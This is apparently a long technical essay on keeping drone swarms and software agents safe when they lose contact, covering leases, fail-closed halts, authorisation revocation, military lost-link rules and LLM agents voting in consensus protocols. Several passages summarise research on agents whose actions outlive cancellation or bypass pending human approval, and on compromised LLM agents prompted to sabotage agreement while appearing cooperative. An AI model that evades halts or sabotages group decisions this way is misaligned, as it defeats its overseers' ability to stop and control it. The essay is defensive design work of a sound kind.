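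Auditing works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which rules out controllers that make random choices. It also can't detect a spoofed satellite signal, since the robot logs the false position and reacts to it correctly. All the trusted processors share a secret key, which carries the same risk as in the faster version of MinBFT, because an attacker who opens one chip can forge tokens from every robot. Gandhi and colleagues exclude attackers with the time and equipment to do this. They also suggest keeping some distance between robots, because a robot could crash into another one before its tokens expire.

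RoboRebound tokens also don't stop both halves of a divided group from flying on. With f = 3, a drone needs four tokens, so if ten correct drones split five and five, each still has enough neighbours to audit it. The tokens show that a drone is following its program, but it takes a lease with seven votes to show that no other part of the group can have authorised something else. The drones in the mine need both checks, and the same trusted processor could enforce them.

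### A fail-closed rule for software agents

Software agents can use a similar rule. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, describes agents that give medical recommendations under rules that may change at any time. Each agent's output passes through a protected area of the processor, which regularly has to confirm with an outside authority that its software and its copy of the rules are in order. This check is called attestation, and the interval between checks is an epoch, which lasts 60 seconds in the medical example. If the time since the last successful attestation exceeds one epoch, the protected area denies every action until contact returns:

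t − t_last > epoch length → deny all actions

Sharma calculates that if 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, up to 8,194 recommendations could follow outdated rules when a change arrives just after a check. An emergency signal could cut the delay to under a second, but if an attacker blocks the signal, the delay returns to the full 60 seconds. A stop order can therefore speed up a halt, with the expiry as a backstop.

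Sharma acknowledges that anyone who can jam the connection to the authority can halt every agent in the area, and so recommends several independent routes to the authority. The evidence for the design is limited. Sharma checked a small model of it, with one agent and 324 distinct states, and found no violation of the rule, but has not measured how fast a real system would respond. A group without a central authority could replace the attestation with a certificate of q votes.

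*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports measurements from a computing job with 16 supervised processes that all depended on one hardware key. After the key was removed, the system killed the first process within 293 milliseconds. The group dropped all 16 from its membership 12.9 seconds later, when their authorisation expired. In an earlier run, all 16 agents queried the key at the same moment, some answers got lost, and every agent halted even though the key was genuine. A fail-closed rule turns ordinary bugs like this into halts, so designers should test it under heavy load.

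Time limits alone may be too loose for software agents, which can take many actions in a few seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests also limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A lease could expire after five seconds or 20 actions, whichever comes first.

Agents often start sub-agents, which also need to stop when the group halts. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ties each sub-agent's credentials to a regular signal from the agent that started it.

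### Acts already in flight

A software agent can stop instantly by doing nothing, but work it has already handed to other systems may continue. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none fully enforced its own pauses, cancellations and timeouts. In five of them, an action could go ahead while a parallel action in the same step was waiting for human approval. When language models ran on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan's remedy is to send every outside action through a separate program that blocks actions from cancelled runs, which works only if no action can bypass that program.

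Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, asked how an operator can confirm that a halt is complete. In their example, an agent puts a job in another company's queue. The operator then successfully cancels the task, withdraws the agent's credential and sees the process end, but the queue has already accepted the job and later runs it.

Their method relies on an epoch number attached to every authorisation:

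1. The operator retires the current number, so that nobody can issue new authorisations under it.
2. Every service that can carry out an action sets up a fence, which means that it refuses all further requests with the old number.
3. Each service lists the requests it accepted before its fence went up.
4. The operator matches every message that was on its way between services with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

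There are three possible verdicts. The authorisation is quiescent if every service has its fence and every old request is accounted for. It is not quiescent if some old work can still take effect. If evidence is missing, the verdict is indeterminate, and waiting longer does not make it quiescent. A service that offers no way to check or block old requests can therefore keep the verdict indeterminate forever.

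Zhu and Wang tested this in 17 cases on one machine. With cancellation alone, the late action took effect in both cases. It also took effect when they retired the number without setting up a fence. When they did both, the service rejected the late action in both cases, and still rejected it after a restart. The tests involved no outside companies' services, so they show that the logic works but not that real services would support it. Quiescence also can't undo actions that have already taken effect, such as an email sent before the fence was set up.

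An expired lease can count as evidence that an agent has halted, but only if the clock is trustworthy, its possible error is known and the lease also covers any work the agent passed on. The drones can meet these conditions if trusted hardware enforces the leases. The group can then treat drone 3 as stopped just over eight seconds after the last votes for it, without hearing from it.

### Restarting

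When the jamming ends, a halted drone may have missed several decisions, and its radio may suddenly deliver old messages. It should stay halted until it has caught up:

1. It loads the votes and locks that it saved before the halt.
2. It asks the others what it missed and waits until it has heard from enough of them to make up seven drones, including itself. Any seven drones include a correct one that voted for the latest decision.
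3. It accepts a decision only with a certificate of seven votes, or if four drones report the same one.
4. It adopts the group's current epoch number and discards messages with older numbers.
5. It asks for a new lease and starts moving only when it has one.

The epoch number rises whenever the group changes its membership or withdraws earlier authorisations, so messages with a lower number are out of date. Raft uses a similar number, called a term. According to *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026), a study of Raft's weaknesses, a Raft leader gives up its role when it sees a higher term. If drones accepted any higher epoch number in the same way, a single compromised drone could announce epoch 1,000,000 and cause all the correct drones to reject each other's messages. A drone should accept a new epoch only with a certificate from the previous one.

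A drone that doesn't save its lease votes can also lose its record of them when it reboots. It might then vote to let drone 8 into the tunnel while drone 3 is still there. It should wait just over eight seconds after rebooting before it votes for any lease.

*HearthNet* (2026) applies similar rules to language-model agents that run a smart home. An agent that restarts after a crash first fetches the current state from a shared record and cites the version of that state in its next message. The root agent, which coordinates the others, rejects commands based on an older version or an expired lease. If an agent crashes halfway through a task, another agent needs a new lease to take over. These rules protect against confused agents but not against a compromised root agent, because all the other agents rely on the root.

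Status messages cannot replace these checks. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* counts an unreachable agent as online again as soon as it sends any message. That is enough for a status display, but it does not show whether the agent has the latest decisions.

### Changing the membership

The group may want to remove a drone that has crashed for good. Only a quorum of the old membership can decide this, which for the ten drones means seven votes, however many are in contact. This prevents two halves of a divided group from expelling each other.

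The old membership also can't keep making decisions after the change. At least four of the seven drones that approved the change are correct, and they stop voting under the old epoch number. That leaves at most six drones that could still vote under it, one short of the old quorum.

For the nine remaining drones, the usual formula gives f = 2 and a quorum of six. That quorum is unsafe if the removed drone had merely crashed, because three of the nine may still be compromised. Two quorums of six may share only those three, which could vote for site A with three correct drones and for site B with the other three. Keeping the quorum at seven prevents this, because any two quorums then share at least five drones, but it also lets three silent drones block a decision. The group should lower its quorum only if it has good evidence that it removed a compromised member, such as two contradictory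 votes with the same signature.

If four drones crash permanently, the other six cannot decide anything, including which drones to remove. An operator then has to use separate authority to set up a new group.

### SWARM+ and the danger of counting live agents

Counting only live agents when setting the quorum lets two halves of a split group make conflicting decisions, as with the drones that recalculated their quorum after a split. If ten agents use a simple majority, they need six votes when all are in contact. If they split evenly, each half counts five live agents and needs only three votes.

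Thareja, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM+*, use a quorum of this kind. Their system distributes scientific computing jobs among agents that each manage some computers. The agents vote in three phases on who takes each job, and the quorum is half of the live agents plus one, rounded up where necessary:

q = ⌈(n_live + 1)/2⌉

They assume that agents may crash or lose contact, including through network partitions, but never lie. They write that under these faults the majority quorum guarantees safety and that no two agents commit to conflicting assignments for the same job.

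Whether that holds in a split depends on how the agents count each other. Each agent regularly reports to a shared database, where the others count the reports. If the agents lose contact with each other but can all still reach the same database, the count stays at ten and the quorum at six, so neither half of an even split can decide. But the database is replicated, and if the split leaves each half with its own working copy, both halves may count five live agents and carry on with a quorum of three. Thareja and colleagues don't explain how the system would prevent this. The coordinators, which assign jobs to groups of other agents, are probably most at risk because they are spread over several sites, while the agents in each group are at one site.

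Their tests don't settle the question. With 110 agents at three sites, the system completed 98.5% of jobs when no agents failed, 97.8% after about 18 agents were killed, and 95.6% after a group of 11 was killed at one site. But a killed agent cannot vote, so these tests never produced two active halves. The tests with a slower network and dropped messages didn't split the group either, though an extra delay of 25 milliseconds cut the share of completed jobs to 15.6%. In the runs with killed agents, the logs recorded at least twice as many assignments as there were jobs, which Thareja and colleagues attribute to the system reassigning jobs after failures. A high completion rate would not show whether two halves had both taken the same job.

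This risk may be acceptable for scientific computing, where running a job twice usually just wastes computer time. It would be much more serious for agents that send payments or enter a mine. Keeping the quorum at six until six of the ten agents had voted to remove the missing ones would remove the risk. But in an even split, neither half could then take on new jobs, and ten working agents would sit idle until the network recovered.

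## Choosing between halting and carrying on

A group that requires seven of ten votes will sometimes leave working drones idle because the votes they need cannot reach them. Whether to accept this depends on what the drones are doing and whether someone wants them to stop.

A better protocol would not remove the choice between halting and carrying on. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved the CAP theorem, which states that a system can have at most two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance at once. Simionato, Strobel and colleagues apply it to robots in *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms* (2025). For the drones, consistency means the whole group follows a single decision, and availability means every working drone can get a decision when it needs one. Partition tolerance means the group keeps working correctly when it splits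 into parts that cannot exchange messages. Drones that rely on radio cannot prevent splits, so during a split they must give up either the single decision or availability.

Suppose a ridge blocks communication between the northern and southern drones just after the northern group has chosen site A, and the southern group needs a site now. The southern drones can decide without hearing from the north and risk choosing site B, or they can wait and have no decision. A designer can still make this choice differently for different actions. For example, the drones could require a single decision before anyone enters the mine, but let each drone keep adding photographs to its own copy of the map.

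### How often the group would have to stop

Suppose the ten drones split into groups of seven and three. The seven can still decide, but only if all of them vote, so a single crashed or compromised drone among them can block the decision. The three must halt. In a split of six and four, neither side has seven votes, so all ten drones halt even if none of them is faulty. The group needs seven votes because it is designed to tolerate three lying drones. If the designer had ruled out lying and used a simple majority, the six could have carried on.

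Drones may also drop out one by one. If each is in contact with the group with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least seven are in contact is:

P = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 10

The last column below shows the chance of a decision if three drones are compromised and withhold their votes, so all seven correct drones must be in contact.

| Chance that each drone is in contact | Chance of a quorum, all drones correct | Chance of a quorum, three drones refusing to vote |
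|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

A jammer adds noise for every receiver in its range, so neighbouring drones lose contact together and stay out of contact until the jammer stops or they move away. Suppose a jammer silences all ten drones 10% of the time. Each drone is then in contact 90% of the time, as in the first row, but the group cannot decide 10% of the time, compared with about 1% when losses are independent.

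Retrying also helps much less when losses are correlated. With independent losses, a second attempt cuts the chance of failure in the first row from 1.3% to under 0.02%, but while a jammer is running, the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Correlation can also help the group. If the jammer runs half the time, the group can decide during the other half, which is much better than the 17% in the last row.

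### The case for halting

A group can recover from a delay but not from a collapsed roof, and there is also a security argument for halting. If drones may act alone whenever they lose contact, an attacker can bypass the vote by jamming their communications. An attacker who has compromised one drone and wants it to enter the wrong site would only need to cut it off from the others, and its solo flight would look like permitted behaviour.

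Halting also makes a silent drone predictable, so the others can plan around it.

Burak Oktenli makes a related case for military systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If a system acts by default while a human supervises, any action it finishes before the human can react was in practice taken without authority. Oktenli therefore wants high-stakes actions to wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrives. The check should sit outside the AI model, because an attacker who can feed the model false information may also persuade it that an action is allowed. A system could still collect sensor data or change its position on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need human approval.

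The essay is an opinion piece with no measurements. Its distinction between reversible and irreversible actions is still useful, because it limits the disruption from halting to actions where a mistake would be permanent.

### What halting costs

A jammer can easily stop a group that halts without a quorum. With ten drones, it has to silence four, or just one if three compromised drones also refuse to vote. Jamming doesn't require breaking encryption or knowing anything about the protocol.

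Stopping can also do harm. People trapped in the mine may run out of air while the drones hover, and a drone that lands in the tunnel may block it for everyone else. Mejias and Roberts (2026) point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that an aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road. To land safely, it has to find possible landing places, judge which carries the lowest risk to people below, and reach it, perhaps with a fault on board.

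One example is a show of about a thousand drones at the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026. Many drones flew out of formation and almost 90 fell into Darling Harbour, though nobody was hurt. Reports blamed radio interference, which could mean lost commands, lost satellite navigation or both. The incident is therefore not good evidence about any particular rule for lost contact. It does show that interference can affect many drones at once, and that designers cannot assume every drone will reach a safe state.

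A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of harm compare at the mine. Suppose the drones split into two groups of five, and each group independently chooses a site, with either site equally likely. They would choose different sites half the time. If entering both sites brings the roof down half the time, carrying on kills the trapped people in one case out of four. Suppose also that each hour of waiting lowers their chance of survival by two percentage points. Halting is then better only if the split lasts less than about 12 hours.

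These numbers are invented, and an attacker can make the real ones worse by starting the jammer when the drones are most divided. The drones also can't wait 12 hours and then act separately, because they would then face the one-in-four risk as well as the delay. They need a better option than halting forever or choosing alone.

### Finishing an act that the group has authorised

One option is to let a drone finish what the group has already approved. If drone 3 holds a certificate with seven second-phase votes for site A, no other part of the group can choose B, so drone 3 can enter A without hearing from anyone. The danger is that the others may have since seen the roof move and voted to withdraw, and drone 3 would not know.

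Under the halt rule, drone 3 would stop within seconds of its lease expiring. To let it finish flying through the tunnel, the group has to grant a lease that covers the whole flight. If the flight takes four minutes, the group can neither count on stopping drone 3 nor safely send a replacement during that time.

Ukraine's armed forces use a version of this option against Russian jamming. Drones that lose their link to the pilot often go down before reaching the target, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025). The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал describes the remedy in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), drawing on Business Insider's interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds and marks a target, then software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it until impact,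 even if the video or command link fails.

The link can fail without jamming. Zhluktenko gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates by satellite and may lose its signal in a steep dive. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes another case, in which a drone launched about 20 kilometres from a Russian vehicle kept its lock despite a poor link and hit the vehicle.

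In these accounts, a human chooses the target while the link works, and the drone doesn't pick a new one afterwards. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 relied somewhat more on automation. According to 24 Канал, the drones lost their signal, continued along a programmed route and automatically struck targets that people had set in advance.

This practice shows that finishing an authorised act can work under heavy jamming. It is less clear how often such drones hit the wrong target, because the accounts come mostly from people who fly or build them and include no error rates. Operators also cannot warn a drone if civilians arrive at the target after it loses contact.

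In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems themselves, argue that NATO should adopt drones that keep navigating and dividing up tasks when communication fails. They report that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, but they don't say how many of these missions lost contact or how those ended. They acknowledge the main weakness of carrying on, which is that once communication begins to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences.

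A strike by a single drone is also an easier case than the mine, because one operator gives one drone one target and no second group can decide differently. Several drones can finish an act without risking conflict only if a quorum approved it before the split.

### US rules on lost communication

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communication. The previous version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be unable, after losing contact, to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

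The remaining, more general rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it may continue within those limits but must stop once it reaches them.

The directive also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it only attacks targets that an operator has selected, even if it tracks them and guides itself to them. The Ukrainian target lock would probably fit this definition. The directive exempts weapons that work only in this way from the special approval by senior officials that many fully autonomous weapons require.

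The directive lists jamming and degraded communication among the possible causes of failure. The Department of Defense asks designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean minimizing the risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that halted at every interruption might therefore be safer than the policy requires but fail its purpose. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, so a civilian designer can borrow its reasoning but isn't bound by it.

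These rules are changing. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require ways for a human to intervene or end an attack, as well as fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Neither requirement would help much during jamming unless the designer also specifies what the weapon does when the human's command cannot reach it.

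### Acting within limits approved in advance

Before a split, the group can also vote on what its members may do during one. At the mine, it could assign each drone a different stretch of hillside to search if it loses contact. Only one drone searches each stretch, so the drones need no further votes. This makes the group less flexible, because a drone that finishes early cannot tell whether it should help its neighbour.

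Before the drones separate, they could even settle the choice of site by agreeing on a default, such as site A if nobody hears otherwise for 12 hours. This is safe only if the group gives up the right to choose B after the split begins. Otherwise, if drone 3 were cut off and the other nine later chose B, drone 3 would still follow the default and enter A. The default therefore doesn't get around the CAP theorem. The group decides early, with less information, so that it can act later without contact.

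For acts that use up a shared resource, the limits can be a budget. If ten software agents share an account with $10,000, each could have permission to spend $1,000 while out of contact. They cannot overdraw the account, and three compromised agents can waste at most $3,000. But an agent that needs $1,500 for something urgent has to wait, even if the other nine don't need their shares.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a budget for irreversible actions by military AI agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo. When an agent's total reaches its budget, the agent must pause until a human authorises more. Several minor actions can therefore trigger a pause even if each one would pass a check on its own. A second budget limits the total for the whole group.

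During a split, only the individual budgets are reliable, because no agent can see what the others are spending. Sahoo's example has eight drones with a budget of 5 each and a group budget of 25. If all eight lost contact, they could together spend 40 without any exceeding its own limit. To guarantee the group limit, each drone's budget would have to be no more than 25 ÷ 8, or about 3.1. Sahoo also restricts an agent to reversible actions if it misses a scheduled check-in, but check-ins in the example are 15 minutes apart, which leaves plenty of time to overspend.

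### Holding, returning and landing

A drone that has no authorised act to finish can still respond in stages. It might hover for the first minute in case the interruption is short, then fly back the way it came until it regains contact, and land if its battery runs low.

Each stage has drawbacks. Hovering drains the battery and keeps the drone within the jammer's range. Returning may restore contact, but ten drones flying to the same point could collide, so the group should assign separate heights and landing spots beforehand. A drone that relies on satellite navigation may also be unable to return if the attacker jams that too. Landing ends the risk of a crash, but the drone may block a road or fall into the attacker's hands. An attacker who knows the stages can choose where to jam so that the drones land where the attacker wants them, which is a reason not to land automatically over hostile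 ground if the drone can still get home.

Sahoo proposes a more general version with five levels. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well humans control the agents:

| Score | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent check-ins |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect themselves, and do anything else only with explicit permission |
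| Below 0.2 | Enter a preset safe state |

The score is the lowest of six measurements, so one serious problem lowers it even if the other five results are good. One of the measurements is 1 − t/t_max, where t is the time since the last check-in and t_max is a limit that the designer chooses. If the limit is 50 seconds, a drone that has lost contact drops to the next level after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The drone has to calculate this measurement itself, because the operator's computer can't send it a score while contact is lost.

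Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission that involves false sensor data rather than a lost link, and has not tested it on real or simulated drones. The thresholds are therefore a starting point at most. The scheme's advantage over a single halt is that it responds differently to a five-second interruption than to a five-minute one.

At every stage, a drone must still avoid collisions, even if its software is faulty or hacked. *Guarded Swarms* (2026) proposes ensuring this with analogue circuits between the control computer and the motors. These circuits limit thrust and tilt, react to nearby objects and can trigger an emergency stop. Each can block an unsafe command within microseconds, whatever the software does.

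The proposal guarantees the safety of each machine, but not that the group will coordinate. This is sensible for drones that lose contact, since a circuit can keep a drone off the tunnel wall without a vote. But the circuit can't detect whether the drone is in the right tunnel, so it doesn't replace the vote on the site. An emergency stop also suits a wheeled robot better than a flying drone, which falls if its motors stop. The published case study illustrates the design with two robots, but experiments have not yet been done.

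### Working apart and merging later

The parts of a divided group can also carry on separately and combine their results when they meet. Simionato and colleagues studied how this affects a ledger shared by robots. They simulated 8, 16 or 24 small robots wandering at random for half an hour in a square arena 1.9 metres wide. The robots could exchange messages only within 10 centimetres, so the swarm kept breaking up into clusters.

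Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a ledger in which every new block of entries refers to the one before it. The robots took turns adding a block about every 15 seconds, and another robot could add the block if the one whose turn it was didn't respond. Clusters that were out of contact added different blocks, so their ledgers branched. When two clusters met, they counted the blocks in each branch, counting a block double if the robot whose turn it was had added it. They kept the branch with the higher total and discarded the other.

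The robots' copies of the blockchain matched in the older blocks but differed in the newest ones. Some robots held a branch that the swarm would later discard, and others had not received the latest blocks. Simionato and colleagues give the example of a rescue in which one branch might record a vote to save person A first and another a vote to save person B first. The robots could then split up, with too few at either place to carry anyone out.

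A robot can reduce the risk by waiting until several more blocks follow the one it wants to act on. Larger swarms needed more of these confirmations, but added blocks faster. To act on consistent information about 80% of the time, a robot needed three confirmations in a swarm of 8, which took about 100 seconds, and six in a swarm of 24, which took about 120 seconds.

Simionato and colleagues then programmed the robots to detect when they were cut off. A robot whose newest block was more than 45 seconds old raised its radio range from 10 to 50 centimetres until it had caught up. In a swarm of 16 robots that waited for four confirmations, this raised the share of consistent information from about 74% to 84% and shortened the wait from 97 to 81 seconds. The robots used the longer range only about 7% of the time, which saves battery. Waiting for ten confirmations took about 200 seconds and brought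 the share to 97%.

That may be good enough for a shared map, where a wrong entry does little harm and the robots can correct it later, but not for entering a mine, where a 3% chance of acting on a decision that the group then discards is too high. The simulation also had no compromised robots, and its robots wandered instead of carrying out a task. Distance caused the splits, so a longer range was an obvious fix, but a jammer might block the stronger signal too.

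The ledger's rules also limited how long a cluster could carry on. After adding a block, a robot could not add another until other robots had added half as many blocks as there were robots in the swarm. With 16 robots, the wait was eight blocks, so only a cluster of at least nine could continue indefinitely. A cluster of five could add at most five blocks before all its members were waiting. Small clusters therefore halted after a few blocks. This kept their branches short, but they might still lose the entries they had already created.

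Other systems avoid discarding anything. Simionato and colleagues describe SwarmDAG, in which the members of each cluster agree among themselves and the clusters later join their ledgers into one branching record. This record keeps every photograph and measurement, but it also keeps contradictory decisions, and the robots still have to work out which one to follow. Merging therefore works well for information but poorly for physical actions, because it cannot undo an action such as sending a drone into the tunnel.

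### Matching the response to the act

The designer should first ask whether the group can undo the action. If it can, carrying on is usually acceptable, and the likelihood of jamming mainly determines whether merging software is worth building. The group should halt by default if the action cannot be undone, because no later merge will repair it. This applies even where jamming is likely, since an attacker could otherwise use jamming to control when the vote applies.

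The hardest case is an urgent, irreversible act in a place where someone is likely to jam the radio. The group has to vote before entering and approve one specific act, with a location and a deadline. If the group cannot specify the act that far ahead, the designer has to either accept that the mission may fail or leave the decision to a human who can be there.

| Can the group undo the act? | Does stopping do serious harm? | Is jamming likely? | Response to losing the quorum | Example |
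|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Halt and wait | Reorganising a shared file store |
| Yes | No | Yes | Carry on separately and merge later | Adding photographs to the map |
| Yes | Yes | No | Carry on within limits approved in advance, then hold | Keeping a hospital's booking service running |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Carry on in areas assigned before the split, and merge later | Searching the hillside for survivors |
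| No | No | No | Halt | Deleting the last backup of a database |
| No | No | Yes | Halt, with spare battery or a second radio link for long waits | Dropping a payload that can wait a day |
| No | Yes | No | Halt before starting; once started, finish if stopping halfway is worse | Lowering medicine to a trapped person |
| No | Yes | Yes | Finish only an act approved before the jamming, within its area and deadline; otherwise return | Entering the mine |

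## Using language-model agents as voters

The protocols so far depend on correct agents that follow their voting rules exactly, which ordinary code does well. Many software agents, and some robots, now run on language models instead. A language model is a program that writes a reply to the text it receives. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, miscount a list of votes or lose track of its own earlier vote, even if nobody is attacking it. A designer can combine such agents with a consensus protocol in three ways:

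- The models negotiate in text until they agree.
- Each model judges the options, while ordinary code turns its judgment into a signed vote and runs the protocol.
- A separate service, replicated across several computers, decides what the agents may do, and the models don't vote.

Experiments suggest that negotiation is unreliable even for very simple decisions.

### Negotiating in text

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number. The task was easy because no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short explanation, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended once two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reached valid consensus if all the honest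 agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 runs without any compromised agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most of the failed groups ran out of time.

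Without adversaries, ordinary code could win this game in one round by having every agent send its number and then adopt the lowest. The models' prompts gave no such rule. They instructed each model to look at what most agents were proposing and to help the group agree, so each had to guess what the others would do.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With Qwen3-14B, 59.1% of runs succeeded when the prompt warned that compromised agents might be present, and 75.4% when it didn't. Groups without the warning also took about half as long to agree. Their prompt also assured them that everyone was honest, which may explain some of the difference.

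El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a four-agent game. All four agents earn the most if they all cooperate, but an agent that cooperates earns nothing if any other agent doesn't. Before choosing, each agent announces one word. In one version, the agents saw messages only from their two neighbours. When the prompt told them about this limit, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling them, all four cooperated every time. The second prompt also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a designer who puts the protocol into a prompt makes the group's liveness depend on the prompt's wording, a problem that code for counting votes doesn't have.

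Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four compromised agents, prompted to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, to eight honest ones. Even one compromised agent sharply reduced the success rate. The failures were again mostly timeouts, and the honest agents rarely stopped with different numbers or with a number none of them had started with.

The stopping rule explains part of this. If the compromised agents never vote to stop, a group with one compromised agent needs stop votes from six of its eight honest agents. A group with two needs seven, and a group with three or four needs all eight, so a single honest agent that doesn't vote to stop can keep the game going until time runs out. The largest group, with four compromised agents out of 12, was also one agent short of the 3f + 1 that Byzantine agreement requires.

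These results don't show that negotiation is safe, because Berdoz and colleagues excluded equivocation. A compromised agent had to send the same message to everyone and could not block or forge messages, so the attack that sent the drones to both sites was impossible in this game. The honest agents also had no locks, so only their own judgment kept them from changing their numbers after others were ready to stop.

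### Trimming extreme values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The agents saw only the proposals from the previous round, and the game lasted a fixed number of rounds. Some compromised agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to make the honest agents' proposals diverge.

With 15 honest agents, agreement is possible in theory with up to seven compromised ones, because 15 + 7 = 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. The models often failed to agree even when fewer agents were compromised. In one set of tests, with ten trials per setting, they agreed seven times with no compromised agents, once with two and three times with four. Extra rounds didn't help much, and with six compromised agents the group never agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results are consistent with the theory,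 because the existence of a suitable protocol doesn't mean that every way of choosing numbers will work.

Anand and Pappas then put a filter between the agents. If f agents may be compromised, code sorts the proposals, removes the f lowest and the f highest, and passes the rest to the model. With this filter, the groups agreed in nearly 100% of trials.

Suppose the ten drones need a shared estimate of how many metres of the tunnel are clear. The seven correct drones estimate 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and the three compromised ones report 0, 49 and 49. A plain average of all ten gives 25.4. The filter removes the three lowest values (0, 18 and 20) and the three highest (27, 49 and 49), which leaves 21, 22, 23 and 25, with an average of 22.75.

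Every value the filter keeps lies between the lowest and highest correct estimates. At most three values are false, so any false value above all the correct ones must be among the three highest, and the filter removes it. The same holds at the low end.

The filter also limits the effect of equivocation. Suppose the compromised drones report 0 three times to some drones and 50 three times to others. After filtering, the first group averages 18, 20, 21 and 22 to get 20.25, and the second averages 22, 23, 25 and 27 to get 24.25. The correct drones started up to 9 metres apart and are now up to 4 metres apart, and repeating the step brings them closer.

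Anand and Pappas caution that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing moderate values. When code averages the remaining values, such proposals do little harm because they lie within the range of the correct ones. The older theorems about these filters cover trimming combined with a fixed rule such as averaging, but in the experiment the language model chose the next number from the trimmed list, so those theorems don't apply. An adversary that kept proposing plausible numbers might still stop the models from agreeing on one.

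The filter even kept working with more than seven compromised agents, where theory gives no guarantee. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their simple attack, in which the adversaries chose extreme values, which the filter removes.

A designer rarely knows how many agents are compromised, but the filter seems to work even when the designer's estimate is too high. When it removed six values from each end, the group agreed in all ten trials with zero, two and four compromised agents. Without it, the group agreed in six, three and two trials, respectively. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, perhaps because the models had fewer and more similar numbers to choose from. In another experiment, where each agent heard from only some of the others, the models mostly agreed without the filter, and it added little.

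Trimming works for quantities such as distances, prices or scores. To choose between site A and site B, the drones need the voting protocol, because neither site is an extreme value to trim and the drones can't enter an average of the two.

### Tests with stronger models

The models in both number games are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their success rates are probably a poor guide to what current models could do. The closest test with recent models is Gao's *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026), which used three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models, without adversaries.

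In the first task, each of four agents knew one private fact about how many workers a business would need in three roles. They exchanged estimates for ten rounds, and the group's decision was the median. Gao counted a run as a success if the decision was within one worker of the correct answer in every role and the agents' own estimates also differed by at most one. In the second task, six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. The table shows successes out of 40 runs when the agents explained their estimates to each other:

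| Model | Combining facts | Spotting the duplicate and the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 5 |

When the agents sent only numbers, no model succeeded in more than eight runs of either task. Sending explanations before a vote therefore seems very useful.

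The second task also shows why code should make the final decision. In 72 of the 240 runs with explanations, the agents still disagreed, but code that took the median got the right answer. A group that waited for all its members to converge would have failed in those runs. Longer discussion could also reduce accuracy. Of the 193 runs with explanations that reached an accurate answer, 37 later lost it at least once.

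Gao's experiment differed from the earlier games. The agents knew that the decision would be a median, and nobody asked them to agree, so some may not have tried to. Gao also set the models to low reasoning effort.

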